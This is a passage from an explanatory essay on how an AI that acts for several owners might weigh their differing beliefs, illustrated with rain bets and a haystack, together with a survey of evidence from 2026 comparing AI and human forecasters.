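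The machine also has to find out what the owners believe. The same referee thought this impractical, because people may be unwilling to state their beliefs or unable to state them precisely enough. Another referee thought the rule removed the problem of cheating, because owners gain from supplying a model that predicts the observations well.

In the rain example, A can gain by lying about the chance of rain. Suppose B honestly reports 0.3 and A, who still believes 0.9, reports 0.77. The lie insures A against a dry day. A's share rises from 0.125 to about 0.25 if it doesn't rain, and falls only from 0.75 to 0.72 if it does. Judged by each member's real beliefs, A's expected utility from the bet rises from −0.47 to −0.44, while B's falls from −0.51 to −0.58. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems he had not solved.

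If an AI system divides the good using its own probabilities, it doesn't need its owners' beliefs, so the owners can't gain by lying about what they believe. It still needs their utilities, which they can exaggerate whether the system uses its own probabilities or their beliefs.

### When the machine's own forecast matters

Neither machine needs its own forecast to divide the good after the weather is known, but a machine that has to act beforehand does. Suppose A and B own a haystack together, and the machine must decide this evening whether to cover it. Each of them loses 4 if the machine covers the hay, and 10 if it leaves the hay uncovered and it rains. A and B now have the same interests and differ only in their beliefs.

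The bet-settling machine starts with equal weights. A expects to lose 9 if the hay stays uncovered, and B expects to lose 3. The average is 6, so the machine covers the hay. After one dry day, the weights are 0.125 for A and 0.875 for B, the weighted average is 3.75, and the machine leaves the hay uncovered. When the owners have the same interests, the machine in effect averages their probabilities once, at the start, and then updates that average. It therefore avoids the reversals that a planner faces if it averages the members' beliefs again after every piece of news.

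A machine that uses its own probability covers the hay if it puts the chance of rain above 0.4. If it forecasts a chance of 0.05 on the first evening and the forecast is good, it leaves the hay uncovered and saves both owners an unnecessary cost. The bet-settling machine would cover the hay anyway, because its own forecast plays no role under the theorem, so this design wastes more as machines get better at forecasting.

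A designer can reduce the waste by having the machine publish its forecast before the owners sign. If they sign first, they will bet on what the forecast will be, since A expects it to favour rain and B expects the opposite. A perfectly reliable forecast would then just settle the bet a day earlier. If the machine first announces a probability of 0.6 and both owners accept it, they have nothing left to bet on. With equal weights, they will choose the equal split, as the other machine would. This overrules neither owner, but it works only if both believe the forecast.

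### How well AI systems forecast

By the autumn of 2026 there was considerable evidence that AI systems forecast well. Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments, in which entrants give probabilities for events such as a new restriction on data centres or a change in the price of oil. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the top two places. One man in Texas built the winning system, and he estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

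A cup of this kind is only a rough test of forecasting skill. Hindustan Times notes that the entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and that the questions look only about four months ahead. A high rank among hundreds of entrants can also be less impressive than it looks. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own systems ranked 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company likened such results to exhibition matches.

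Metaculus ran a stricter comparison in the first months of 2026. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same 99 questions, and the AI systems could not see the professionals' answers. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the AI team scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals were therefore narrowly ahead, by a margin that could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, an AI team had scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual AI system in the 2026 comparison.

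In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar claim about superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison relied on forecasts people had made in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. Together, the results suggest that the best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months, and better than most people who might own such a system.

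A machine that acts has to predict what will happen if it covers the hay and what will happen if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for the article thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters at this. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a machine. Floods are more common in towns that have just issued a flood warning, but withholding the warning would not prevent the flood.

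### What a good record settles

A long public record of accurate forecasts gives the owners a reason to adopt the machine's probability, at least for questions like those in the record. This record is better evidence than most planners can offer, because the owners can check it before they sign. If both owners adopt the machine's probability, they no longer disagree about the facts. The two designs then lead to the same choices, as long as the weights are the same and the machine adds utilities.

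If B still disagrees, the machine could be wrong this time, even though its record shows that it is more accurate on average. B may have seen clouds that the machine's sensors missed, which would matter as much as the fishermen's sandbar did. The machine's record also counts for less on questions about events decades away, or questions that nobody will ever be able to score.

Accuracy doesn't give the machine authority over B's own decisions either, though a good track record is a sensible reason for her to agree in advance to let it decide.

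The machine's forecasting skill doesn't matter for the bet on rain itself. The machine that adds utilities refuses the bet and the bet-settling machine accepts it, both without a forecast. Even if a machine knew it would rain, someone would still have to decide whether B should get half of the good or a quarter.
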